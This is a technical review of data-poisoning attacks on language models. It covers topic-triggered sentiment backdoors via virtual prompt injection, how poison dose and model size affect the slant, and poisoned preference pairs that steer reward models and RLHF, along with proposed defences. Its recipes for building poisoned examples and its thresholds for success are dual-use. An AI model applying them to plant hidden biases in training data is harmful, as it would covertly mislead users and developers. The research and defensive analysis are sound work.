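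"Targeted poisoning" is an awkward fit too. As the survey uses the term, the attacker has specific test inputs in mind and shouldn't expect the effect to carry over to others, whereas virtual prompt injection targets questions that nobody has written yet. The subpopulation attack is a closer match. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced it in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) as a way to cause errors on naturally occurring inputs. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes it as targeting a distribution of inputs instead of isolated points, while leaving predictions outside that group unchanged. The Biden attack fits that description well, except that a subpopulation attack tries to make the model inaccurate, and a critical answer about Biden may contain no error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov coined "meta-backdoor" for this kind of attack, and their slanted summaries could also be correct.

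Other researchers use "backdoor" more broadly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a classifier that labels green cars as birds, and calls this a "semantic backdoor" although nobody tampers with the photographs at test time. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) treats any implanted rule of the form "if the trigger is present, produce the attacker's output" as a backdoor, and cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. *Lethe* (2025) classifies virtual prompt injection as a "triggerless" backdoor but also describes the topic as its trigger. Researchers use "semantic" inconsistently too. Das and colleagues use it for triggers defined by meaning, while Cinà and colleagues use a near-identical term for changes such as adding sunglasses to a photograph of a face.

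The term "backdoor" is defensible in the broad sense, because the behaviour is conditional and the model seems normal otherwise. But it misleadingly suggests a secret entrance for the attacker's private use, and it may also encourage the wrong defences. Of the standard defences in the survey, one reconstructs the trigger from the model and another filters suspicious inputs after release. A question about Biden contains no foreign pattern to filter out, so removing the trigger would mean removing Biden from the question.

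### Where the subject ends

The trigger "discussing Joe Biden" is hard to apply to some prompts, such as one that mentions Biden in passing, one that refers to him only as "he", one about the Democratic Party, or one about Biden in another language. Yan and colleagues tested none of these. They acknowledge that a more complicated trigger scenario should make the boundary harder to learn, and that they didn't study this systematically.

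The gap matters more than it may seem, because it leaves open what the model had actually learned. Every question about Biden that the researchers print contains his name. Their contrast prompts, about people such as Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, changed the subject and the name together. The results therefore fit a model that reacts to the subject, but they also fit one that reacts to the word "Biden". In the second case, the best-known topic trigger would really be a token trigger that happens to be common. Two further tests would tell them apart:

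| | Prompt contains the name | Prompt doesn't contain the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt is about Biden** | 44.5% negative | No test: "What did the 46th US president do about student debt?" |
| **Prompt is about something else** | No test: "Plan a weekend in Wilmington, Joe Biden's home town." | Little change on contrast prompts |

The Wilmington request mentions Biden only in passing. If the model reacts to the name, the itinerary might include a negative remark about him. If it reacts to the subject, the user should get an ordinary list of museums and restaurants. In the closest experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced names in news articles with their trigger word, and the summaries became more positive. But they chose names that appeared in both the article and its reference summary, so these were usually central to the story, and their training procedure had tied the slant to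 the word itself.

A question that refers to Biden by a pronoun is a weaker test than one that calls him the 46th president, provided the model can connect that description to him. Someone might ask about Biden's health care plan and then "What has he done about drug prices?" The second message omits his name, but the first still contains it, so a model that reacts to the name might pass this test as well. Alpaca's examples are single exchanges, so a model might also fail the pronoun test only because it handles follow-up questions badly.

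If the set contains only questions about Biden, it excludes a question about the Democratic Party's health policy, even though a good answer would probably mention him. The phrase "discussing Joe Biden" describes such an answer as well as it describes a prompt, but the formal definition classifies only prompts and doesn't cover a subject that first comes up in the reply. A model generates each word of its answer based on the words so far, so the slant could plausibly begin where Biden's name appears. The small change for Harris is only weak evidence against this, because an answer about her can leave out Biden's record much more easily than an answer about the party he led.

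The guidelines required English for both training and test questions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked translation models, with Russian and German abbreviations for the Soviet Union as triggers, but each trigger was in its model's source language, so their experiment didn't test whether a slant planted in one language appears in another. A test on Biden could compare French, which keeps the spelling of his name, with Japanese or Arabic, which write it in a different script. If the slant survived in French and disappeared in Japanese, that would suggest that the model was reacting to the spelling. The test would need a model that is fluent in all of these languages, because a small model tuned mostly on English might give a Japanese answer too thin to contain any opinion.

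## How much poisoned instruction data is needed, and why targets differ

The model that gave 44.5% negative answers about Biden was trained on 520 poisoned examples, but a tenth as many would have worked nearly as well. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of poisoned examples in the same set of 52,000 and asked each model the same 200 questions.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | Negative answers about Biden |
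|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | about 40% |
| 260 | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |
| 1,040 | 2% | no further rise |

The first 26 poisoned examples added about one percentage point each, the next 26 roughly half a point each, and the 208 after that about 0.02 points each. With only 200 test questions, the difference between 40% at 52 examples and 44.5% at 260 could be chance, so 52 examples may already have had their full effect. One annotator could write 52 examples in a day. Planting a fixed line of code took far more poisoned data. It had no effect when less than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and the effect kept growing up to 2%.

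### Why the effect levels off

Yan and colleagues blame test questions that leave no room for criticism. That is probably part of the explanation, but the training answers may matter just as much. text-davinci-003, which wrote those answers, gave negative answers to only 44% of the test questions when given the same instruction. If the rate was similar on the training questions, almost 300 of the 520 poisoned answers weren't negative. A model that imitates this mixture will end up near 44% negative, and more of the same data won't raise that rate.

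The two explanations differ on whether harsher answers would help an attacker. If the questions set the limit, harsher answers won't help much. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) used at most 100 poisoned answers, but they were much blunter, written about Biden in the manner of a Fox News personality. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the top of the bias scale. The comparison with Yan and colleagues' experiment is loose because the questions, judge and models all differed. Still, it suggests that 44.5% is the limit for their mild answers, and that a small number of harsher ones could do more.

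The number of poisoned examples is also a crude measure of dose, because some examples are stronger than others. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) put 10 poisoned examples into sets of 1,000 to make models mention a chosen term, such as a year or a country, whenever they wrote a poem. The models used the term in 26.0% of new poems when each poisoned poem contained it once, and in 57.7% when each contained it five times. In a smaller test on story writing, using 20 examples instead of 10 raised the rate for one person's name from 4.8% to 28.6%. These tests measured mentions rather than sentiment, but stronger examples very likely have a larger effect on sentiment too.

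### Share or absolute number

Yan and colleagues kept the training set at 52,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. Their results at different poisoning rates therefore don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would still work in a larger training set.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models trained on more data don't need many more poisoned documents. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

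Producing gibberish is very different from expressing a slanted opinion, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning as in pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of harmless instructions in the data increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

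Draganov and colleagues found the opposite in *Phantom Transfer*, where they planted a sentiment using poisoned examples that never named its target. Gemma 3, a Google model, became about as positive towards Catholicism when trained on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, a 40% poisoned share in both cases. This is a narrower test than Souly and colleagues', since the set only doubled in size and no realistic attacker supplies 40% of a training set.

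The results conflict less than they seem to, because the clean examples had different effects. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, the harmless instructions never contained the trigger, so adding 99,000 of them did not train the model to respond to it differently. Draganov and colleagues' main attack has no trigger. It pairs ordinary prompts with subtly slanted answers, so clean answers to ordinary prompts directly counteract it by training the model toward its usual tone.

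A topic trigger falls in between. Clean examples contradict a slant against Biden only if they are about him, not about cooking or grammar. Yan and colleagues held the poison at 260 examples and mixed in increasing numbers of normal answers about Biden. The last column below shows what would happen if negative answers fell exactly in proportion to the poisoned share of the Biden examples, including the seven already in Alpaca.

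| Normal Biden examples added | Poisoned share of all Biden examples | Negative answers | If exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 65% | 29.0% | 30% |
| 260 | 49% | 21.5% | 23% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 18% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 15% |

The fit is surprisingly good. The effect fell by more than two-thirds, even though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same and their share of the whole set hardly changed. The effect of a topic trigger seems to depend on the share of poisoned examples among those about the target. This interpretation rests on five data points for one politician, so it needs a proper test.

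Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model trained on just those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the resulting copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

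Their explanation is that the poison alone leaves the model unable to tell what the German goes with, the number task or the name. The ordinary lists show that it isn't the task. A simple regression model puts this into a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when the prompt contains the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. However much clean data the developer adds, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p),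 a limit set by the number of poisoned examples.

It is unclear how far this carries over to sentiment. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned data contains no German, whereas a slanted answer about Biden states the opinion openly and so needs less help from clean data. The matching clean data would be normal answers about other politicians, which could teach the model that the slant applies only to Biden. Nobody seems to have tested whether those answers would also strengthen the slant.

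### Fifty-two examples in a set of a million

Suppose an attacker's 52 examples, which produced about 40% negative answers in a set of 52,000, end up in a set of a million, roughly the size that Lambert gives for an excellent current model. The forecast depends on which quantity matters:

| What matters | Before | After | Forecast of negative answers | Examples needed to keep 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
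| Number of poisoned examples | 52 | 52 | 40% | 52 |
| Share of the whole set | 0.1% | 0.005% | about 3% | 1,000 |
| Share of the examples about Biden | 88% | 28% | about 13% | 1,000 |

The 3% estimate comes from drawing a straight line from zero to 0.05%, the lowest dose Yan and colleagues tried. It may be too low, since the measured part of the curve is steepest at the start. The 13% estimate is based on the assumptions that the larger set mentions Biden as often as Alpaca did, which would mean about 135 clean examples, and that the effect again falls in proportion.

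The 13% forecast has the best support for a famous target, though the evidence is weak. For an obscure target, it becomes the same as the forecast based on the number of poisoned examples. If a million clean examples never mention a small firm, they can't contradict 52 poisoned ones, so 52 would still be enough. A large training set would therefore protect a president much better than it would protect a regional bank.

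Even in that case the poison might lose some strength. Yan and colleagues trained in batches of 128, so 52 poisoned examples in 52,000 meant about one in every eight batches. The same 52 in a million would mean about one in every 150 batches. Clarke and colleagues saw the effect weaken once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted language-switching behaviour, which suggests that the effect could fade during long gaps between poisoned examples. But they also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poison, in which case spreading the examples out would work better than clumping them together.

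### Larger models

Yan and colleagues compared models with 7 and 13 billion parameters at a 1% poison rate and found little difference in negative sentiment. They suspect that the attack had already reached its limit on the smaller model. The larger model also trained for more epochs (passes through the data) at a lower learning rate, so size wasn't the only difference.

The researchers trained the larger models with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each table cell gives the share of negative answers from the clean model and the poisoned model.

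| Parameters | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5% → 33.0% | 3.0% → 61.0% | 12.5% → 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 1.5% → 35.5% | 4.5% → 56.5% | 14.0% → 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 1.0% → 39.0% | 5.0% → 65.5% | 11.5% → 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 0.5% → 40.5% | 5.5% → 72.5% | 15.5% → 28.0% |

The largest model's sentiment shifted most for every target. But the increase over the smallest model is modest given that the largest has nine times as many parameters, and the shift for OpenAI dips at 13 billion parameters.

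Bowen and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their scenario was a company that trains on news with an accidental political lean, but the method is the same as in a deliberate attack. Claude 3 wrote 150 questions about Biden and Fox-style answers to them. The researchers kept 50 questions for testing and mixed the rest into passages from books. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned (0 to 100 examples). After each of five epochs, a judge model scored the bias, and the researchers subtracted the score the model had before training.

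Larger models learned more bias. After five epochs, the bias score rose by 0.040 for each unit of the logarithm of model size (p = 0.022). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large would score about 0.09 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. After one epoch, the slope was about half as steep and could easily be due to chance. In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models clearly learned less bias. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust.

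Other studies give weak evidence that larger models are easier to steer. Draganov and colleagues tried to instil positive sentiment toward 30 public figures in Gemma 3 models, and succeeded for more of the figures at 27 billion parameters than at 4 or 12 billion. Sun and colleagues found no reliable link between model size and planted mentions across 12 models. Size may have some effect, but the dose, the wording of the poison and the training settings all seem to matter more.

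A figure such as "52 examples" holds only for a particular training run, because the training settings can matter a great deal. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models trained with LoRA produced the planted word in 43.1% of outputs, and models trained with full fine-tuning did so in only 4.7%. They think that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence too thinly over the model's weights. But Yan and colleagues got more steering from full fine-tuning than from LoRA on all three targets. Sun and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, on only about a thousand examples, so those models may have learned too little overall.

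### Why OpenAI moved further than abortion

At the same 1% poisoning rate, negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that a model's opinion is easier to override when its pretraining data contains little text about the subject. People have argued about abortion for decades, so pretraining data contains a great deal about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly recent subject in 2023.

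The researchers didn't measure how much text about each subject the model had been trained on. The figures for text-davinci-003, which generated the poisoned answers, suggest a simpler explanation.

| Target | text-davinci-003, openly told to be negative | Poisoned 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Biden | 44.0% | 44.5% |
| Abortion | 34.0% | 32.0% |

The unpoisoned text-davinci-003 shows the same gap between targets, so the poisoned answers about abortion were probably milder from the start, and the model trained on them copied that mildness. A question about abortion often calls for both sides, and a writer told to be negative only "when appropriate" might well give both.

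Results from Das and colleagues support this. They repeated virtual prompt injection on a Llama 2 chat model, using GPT-4 to write the poisoned answers and a judge to score the negativity of the model's responses from 0 to 1. At a 5% poison rate, responses about abortion scored 0.25 and those about OpenAI scored 0.51. When GPT-4 instead wrote a normal answer followed by a slanted one, the scores were 0.52 and 0.53. Changing the poisoned answers nearly closed the gap, even though the model's pretraining was the same.

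The pretraining hypothesis may still be partly right. When Yan and colleagues switched the 7-billion-parameter model from full fine-tuning to LoRA, the sentiment shift was 88% as large as before for OpenAI and 71% for Biden, but only 16% for abortion. Opinions on abortion seem harder to change when training is weak, as the hypothesis predicts. However, milder poisoned answers about abortion could have the same effect, and Alpaca may also have contained more clean examples about abortion than about OpenAI.

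Evidence from other targets is mixed. Among Draganov and colleagues' 30 public figures, poisoning in a figure's favour tended to have a larger effect when the model's sentiment toward that figure was already positive, though the pattern was weak in the largest model. This suggests that the direction of existing sentiment matters as well as the amount of text behind it. Sun and colleagues found that words common in pretraining data were easier to plant, contrary to the hypothesis. But they measured only whether the model used a word, and a common word can be easy to elicit even if sentiment toward it is hard to change.

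A better test would compare old and new companies using poisoned answers that a judge had rated equally negative. Until someone runs that test, the wording of the poisoned answers is the better explanation for most of the gap between OpenAI and abortion.

### Praise and criticism

In Yan and colleagues' results, poisoning increased criticism of Biden by 44.5 points and praise of him by 10.5. Praise could have risen by only 17.5 points, though, and it rose by 60% of that, so the difference doesn't by itself show that criticism is easier to plant than praise.

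| Target | Praise | Share of the room gained | Criticism | Share of the room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 82.5% → 93.0% | 60% | 0.0% → 44.5% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 82.0% → 97.0% | 83% | 6.0% → 72.0% | 70% |
| Abortion | 35.5% → 73.0% | 58% | 10.0% → 32.0% | 24% |

By this measure praise did better for every target. In plain percentage points, criticism did better for Biden and OpenAI, and praise for abortion.

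However, the room for criticism is overstated, because some questions can't sensibly get a negative answer. A fairer limit might be what text-davinci-003 achieved when explicitly told to be positive or negative. By that standard, criticism reached 92% to 101% of the possible gain, while praise reached 68% for Biden, 78% for abortion and 97% for OpenAI. This reverses the ranking of praise and criticism again for two of the three targets. Percentage points measure how many answers changed, but none of these calculations shows whether a model learns praise or criticism more easily.

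Praise damaged the answers less than criticism did, which was its one clear advantage for an attacker. GPT-4's ratings of answer quality, on a ten-point scale, fell by 0.7 for praise of Biden and by 2.0 for criticism of him. The drops were 1.0 for praise and 2.6 for criticism of OpenAI, and 0.7 and 1.0 for abortion.

Das and colleagues found praise much harder to plant than criticism, but their scale made that result almost inevitable. The judge scored only negativity, from 0 to 1, so neutral and glowing responses both got zero. The clean model scored 0.13, which meant that poisoning for praise could lower the score by at most 0.13, while poisoning for criticism could raise it by up to 0.87. On average, virtual prompt injection moved the score to 0.11 for praise and 0.37 for criticism, or about 15% and 28% of the largest possible change. Praise still shows the smaller effect, but because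 the scores are rounded to two decimals, the 15% could be anything from 8% to 22%.

They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the judge. Before any poisoning, the model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, was higher on the positive training answers than on the negative ones. For Biden, it was 7.24 for praise and 5.39 for criticism. They infer that praise is harder to learn. This is plausible, but perplexity also reflects style and word choice. Gushing prose might have high perplexity even if the opinion is not unexpected, and praise in a flatter style might be as easy to learn as criticism.

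Baumgärtner and colleagues, who poisoned preference pairs, found criticism harder to plant than praise. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because both tones started near zero on their measure. Criticism may have been harder because an unprompted attack on a company looks out of place in most helpful answers, while a recommendation fits naturally into many. They also used a different training method from Das and colleagues, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of whether the opinion is positive or negative.

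Differences in baseline and scale therefore explain much of why praise appears weak in Das and colleagues' work and in Yan and colleagues' raw percentages, but they don't explain Baumgärtner and colleagues' finding. An invented company such as Norvik would allow a cleaner comparison. A model starts with no opinion of it, so a judge whose scale extends equally far in both directions could measure praise and criticism from the same starting point.

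## Poisoned preference pairs in reward models and RLHF

In RLHF, poisoned preference pairs affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran the main experiment on the subject, in which the attacker wanted answers to general prompts to mention a target in a chosen tone. Despite the indirect route, RLHF often strengthened the poison's effect. One model praised its target in 3% of answers before RLHF and in nearly all of them afterwards.

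### How a false preference reaches the final model

Suppose an attacker wants praise for Norvik, the fictional carmaker, and adds pairs to a public preference dataset in which the better answer praises the company. A developer downloads the dataset and trains a model in five steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the preferred answers. A few of them praise Norvik, so the model starts to do so occasionally.
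2. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it comes to score praise of Norvik highly.
3. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt.
4. The reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. If any of the 32 praises Norvik, it will probably win.
5. The developer fine-tunes the language model on the winners, then goes back to step 3.

The attacker does nothing after publishing the pairs. Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary best-of-N training, and each repetition starts from a model that praises Norvik more often than the model before it.

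### What each kind of pair teaches

To make the poison, Baumgärtner and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite good answers from existing datasets so that they mentioned the target in the wanted tone. An answer about preventing wrinkles, for example, gained a line about Coca-Cola preventing thirst. PaLM 2 also wrote versions with the opposite tone, called contrast answers. The researchers combined these with answers that had lost in the original data:

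| Pair | Marked as better | Marked as worse | Lesson for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison vs rejected | Praise of Norvik | An original losing answer | Favourable mentions are good |
| Poison vs contrast | Praise of Norvik | Criticism of Norvik | The tone matters |
| Rejected vs contrast | An original losing answer | Criticism of Norvik | A hostile mention is worse than none |

A simplified scoring rule shows why the attacker needs all three kinds of pair. Suppose the answers are otherwise equally good, and the reward model adds m points for any mention of Norvik, then adds t points if the mention is favourable or subtracts t if it is hostile. Praise scores m + t, criticism scores m − t, and an answer that doesn't mention Norvik scores 0. The poison-vs-rejected pairs require only that m + t is above 0. A reward model with m = 5 and t = 0 meets that requirement, but it scores criticism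 as highly as praise. The poison-vs-contrast pairs make t positive, and the rejected-vs-contrast pairs make t larger than m, so that criticism scores below 0.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained some reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of assistant conversations, with 1,000 poison-vs-rejected pairs as the only poisoned data. These models preferred the poisoned answer to the good original in 99.6% of test pairs, but they also preferred a mention in the wrong tone to the good original more than 99% of the time. When 500 pairs of each contrast type were added, the reward models chose the good original over a wrong-tone mention in 78.7% of cases, about as often as a clean reward model did. They still preferred the poisoned answer to the original in 87.8% of cases.

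Learning the tone also seems to take more data than learning the name. When the researchers halved all three kinds of pairs, the preference for poisoned answers barely changed, at 86.2%, but the original answer's win rate against wrong-tone mentions fell to 20.6%.

Even the full dose of poisoned pairs didn't always train the reward model to favour the intended tone. One reward model, poisoned in favour of Pfizer on the other dataset, chose a good original answer over criticism of Pfizer only 34.7% of the time. The language model trained with it still praised Pfizer in 99.5% of its answers, probably because the poisoned fine-tuning examples contained only praise, so the language model rarely wrote criticism that the reward model could pick.

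### One attack, two poison rates

The other dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), comes from Reddit, where users' votes determine which of two replies counts as better. It has about nine pairs per question, but the researchers used only the most popular reply to each for supervised fine-tuning, so the two training stages had very different poison rates.

| | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | 348,718 | 43,835 |
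| Poisoned pairs added | 3,500 (1.0%) | 2,000 (4.6%) |
| Original SFT examples | 38,984 | 43,835 |
| Poisoned SFT examples added | 2,000 (5.1%) | 1,000 (2.3%) |

These percentages are relative to the original data, so the poison's shares of the enlarged sets are slightly lower. HH-RLHF's pair rate is more than four times SHP's, but its SFT rate is less than half of SHP's. In the attack that poisoned 1% of the preference data, about one in twenty fine-tuning examples promoted or attacked the target.

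The results fit both rates. After supervised fine-tuning, the attacks that aimed for praise produced about twice as many of the answers the attacker wanted on SHP as on HH-RLHF. After three rounds of best-of-N, they produced considerably more on HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in many other ways, though, so the rates may not fully explain the results.

### What the poisoned models did

The six targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Combining them with two tones and two datasets gave 24 attacks. The reward model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, and the language model was the 11-billion-parameter version. On clean test pairs, the poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean ones, at about 72% on HH-RLHF and 73% on SHP, so a developer who checked only this score would not have detected the poisoning.

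The table gives averages over the six targets. A wanted answer names the target in the tone the attacker chose. The last column uses the researchers' standard for success, which requires the share of wanted answers to rise and to reach at least 10% after three rounds.

| Dataset and tone | Reward model prefers poisoned answer to good original (clean → poisoned) | Wanted answers (after SFT → after three rounds) | Successful attacks |
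|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, praise | 30.5% → 95.2% | 9.6% → 99.8% | 6 of 6 |
| HH-RLHF, criticism | 13.9% → 80.4% | 1.3% → 32.8% | 4 of 6 |
| SHP, praise | 62.1% → 91.2% | 19.3% → 71.5% | 5 of 6 |
| SHP, criticism | 67.4% → 88.5% | 6.3% → 13.5% | 3 of 6 |

Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In nine of them, at least 95% of answers praised the target by the end. These nine covered all six targets on HH-RLHF, plus Antifa, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood on SHP. Baumgärtner and colleagues also count Shell on SHP, but its 95.2% includes mentions in any tone, and praise alone reached 93.4%. Among attacks that aimed for criticism, the highest rate was 75.2%, for Planned Parenthood on HH-RLHF.

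Five of the six failures were attempts to plant criticism. On HH-RLHF, poisoning raised the reward models' preference for criticism by 67 points and for praise by 65, but the preference for criticism ended lower because it had started lower in the clean reward models. After supervised fine-tuning, the language models also wrote much less criticism than praise, despite equal numbers of poisoned examples, so the reward models had fewer critical responses to choose from.

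The remaining failure was praise of Coca-Cola on SHP, which reached only 6.1% even though the reward model preferred the poisoned answer in 94.0% of test pairs. PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned answers in those pairs, but in training the reward model scored the language model's own answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues suspect that in the weaker attacks, the language model's own mentions of the target differed too much from the poisoned examples. In successful attacks, the few answers that named the target clustered at the top of the reward model's ranking. In some failures they were spread more evenly, so best-of-N had no preference for them to amplify.

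### Why a small share can grow so fast

The successful attacks often started slowly. In the attack meant to make the model praise refugees, the share of answers the attacker wanted on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% over the three rounds.

A theoretical result explains this shape. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a model that repeatedly trains on selected samples of its own output. Higher-scoring samples have a better chance of selection. If the number of samples is very large and the model learns the selected ones perfectly, one round changes the probability of an answer y as follows:

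$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}$$

If praise of Norvik scores two points above everything else, its odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in every round. A model that praises Norvik in 1% of answers would do so in 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three. Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring answer instead of choosing by chance, so it can increase the praise even faster.

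Under the formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero however high its score, so the attacker benefits from poisoning the fine-tuning data too. After enough rounds, the model produces only the highest-scoring of the answers it could already write at the start. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score still rises when the developer mixes in original data at every round, though this limits how far the model can drift.

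Deliberate manipulation can spread through the same loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment in which an attack on an image generator targeted the preference labels of 20% of the pairs. Repeated retraining moved the generator steadily away from the images users preferred, and a limited amount of real data did not prevent this drift.

### The two thresholds

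Baumgärtner and colleagues looked for the conditions under which an attack works and found two cut-offs. With one exception, every successful attack had a reward model that preferred the poisoned answer to the good original in at least 82.8% of poisoned pairs. Every attack succeeded if the language model named the target in the wanted tone more than 5.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning.

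Sorting all 24 attacks by both cut-offs shows how different they are:

| | Target in more than 5.3% of samples | Target in 5.3% or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-model accuracy of 82.8% or more** | 12 succeeded, 0 failed | 5 succeeded, 3 failed |
| **Reward-model accuracy below 82.8%** | No cases | 1 succeeded, 3 failed |

Nearly all the successful attacks had high accuracy, but some attacks with high accuracy still failed. In these experiments, every attack that started above 5.3% succeeded, as did six that started lower. All the attacks that started above 5.3% also had a strongly poisoned reward model, so it is unknown whether a high starting share would make up for a weakly poisoned one.

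A short calculation shows why the starting share matters. If each sample names the target with probability p, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

At p = 5.3%, the reward model has at least one wanted answer to pick from for about 82% of prompts. At p = 1%, this falls to about 27%, and even a perfectly poisoned reward model can't pick a wanted answer for the other 73%.

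The calculation assumes that the 32 samples are independent and that p is the same for every prompt. Samples drawn separately from one prompt can reasonably be treated as independent, but p should vary between prompts because Coca-Cola comes up more easily in a question about chicken wings than in one about buying shares. If p were 10.6% for half of the prompts and zero for the rest, the average would still be 5.3%, but only 49% of the sets would contain a wanted answer.

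The 5.3% figure is also ambiguous. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of the fine-tuned model's samples, but the same figures appear elsewhere as shares of top-ranked answers. The second reading seems more likely, because some models named the target far more often than it appeared in their training examples. For instance, the rate of praise for Shell on SHP was 31.1% after fine-tuning on data in which about 5% of examples contained it. If 5.3% is the share of top-ranked answers and the reward model always ranks a mention first, only about 0.17% of single samples need to name the target.

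That uncertainty affects Baumgärtner and colleagues' inference that an attacker who can poison only the reward model will probably succeed only if the clean language model already names the target in more than 5.3% of samples. They didn't run this attack, and almost no target would meet that threshold. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) counted names in clean models' answers to 8,552 HH-RLHF test prompts. No model mentioned Tesla more than 10 times (0.1%) or Donald Trump more than 38 times (0.4%). If the true threshold is nearer 0.17%, Trump would meet it and Tesla would narrowly miss it. But mentions of Trump presumably cluster in answers to questions about politics, so the reward model would have few such answers to favor on other topics.

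### Why a clean reward model blocks much of the effect

Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model rerank the answers from their poisoned language models. After supervised fine-tuning and the first round of best-of-N, the clean model rarely gave the top rank to answers that named the target, even though the poisoned reward model had picked them out. It did so often only once most of the answers named the target and there were few others to choose from.

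Best-of-N amplifies only what the reward model scores highly. If 5% of samples praise Norvik and that praise doesn't affect their scores, about 5% of the winners will praise it too, and the next model will be no more biased than the last. If the reward model gives irrelevant praise lower scores, the share will shrink. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored the good original above the version with added praise in about 70% of pairs, and above the version with added criticism in 86%.

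This protection looks less secure on SHP, where the clean reward model scored the poisoned rewrite above the good original in 62% of pairs for praise and 67% for criticism. This may be because PaLM 2's prose was more polished than the average Reddit comment.

The test may also understate the protection, because the researchers only re-ranked existing answers and never trained on the clean reward model's choices. The answers from later rounds came from a language model that a poisoned reward model had already shaped. If the reward model had been clean from the start, most answers would probably never have come to name the target. This is why keeping the data for the two stages separate is proposed as a defence.

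A later experiment biased a reward model without corrupting the preference rankings. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond in two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half the time it gave a good answer that included the word "AI", and otherwise it gave a worse answer without the word. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers honestly for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, an answer with the word ranked above one without it, while the reverse was true in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word itself. Using it for best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing the word from 20% to 60%.

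Hahm and colleagues then switched to reward models from other sources, which had no bias toward the word. The share still rose with the number of samples, because the reward models picked the better answers and those answers contained the word. When answers with and without the word were equally good, the effect disappeared. A clean reward model can therefore stop praise that adds nothing to an answer, but not praise that reliably accompanies better answers. Making praise accompany better answers is harder than just inserting it, since the model must also write worse answers when it leaves the target out.

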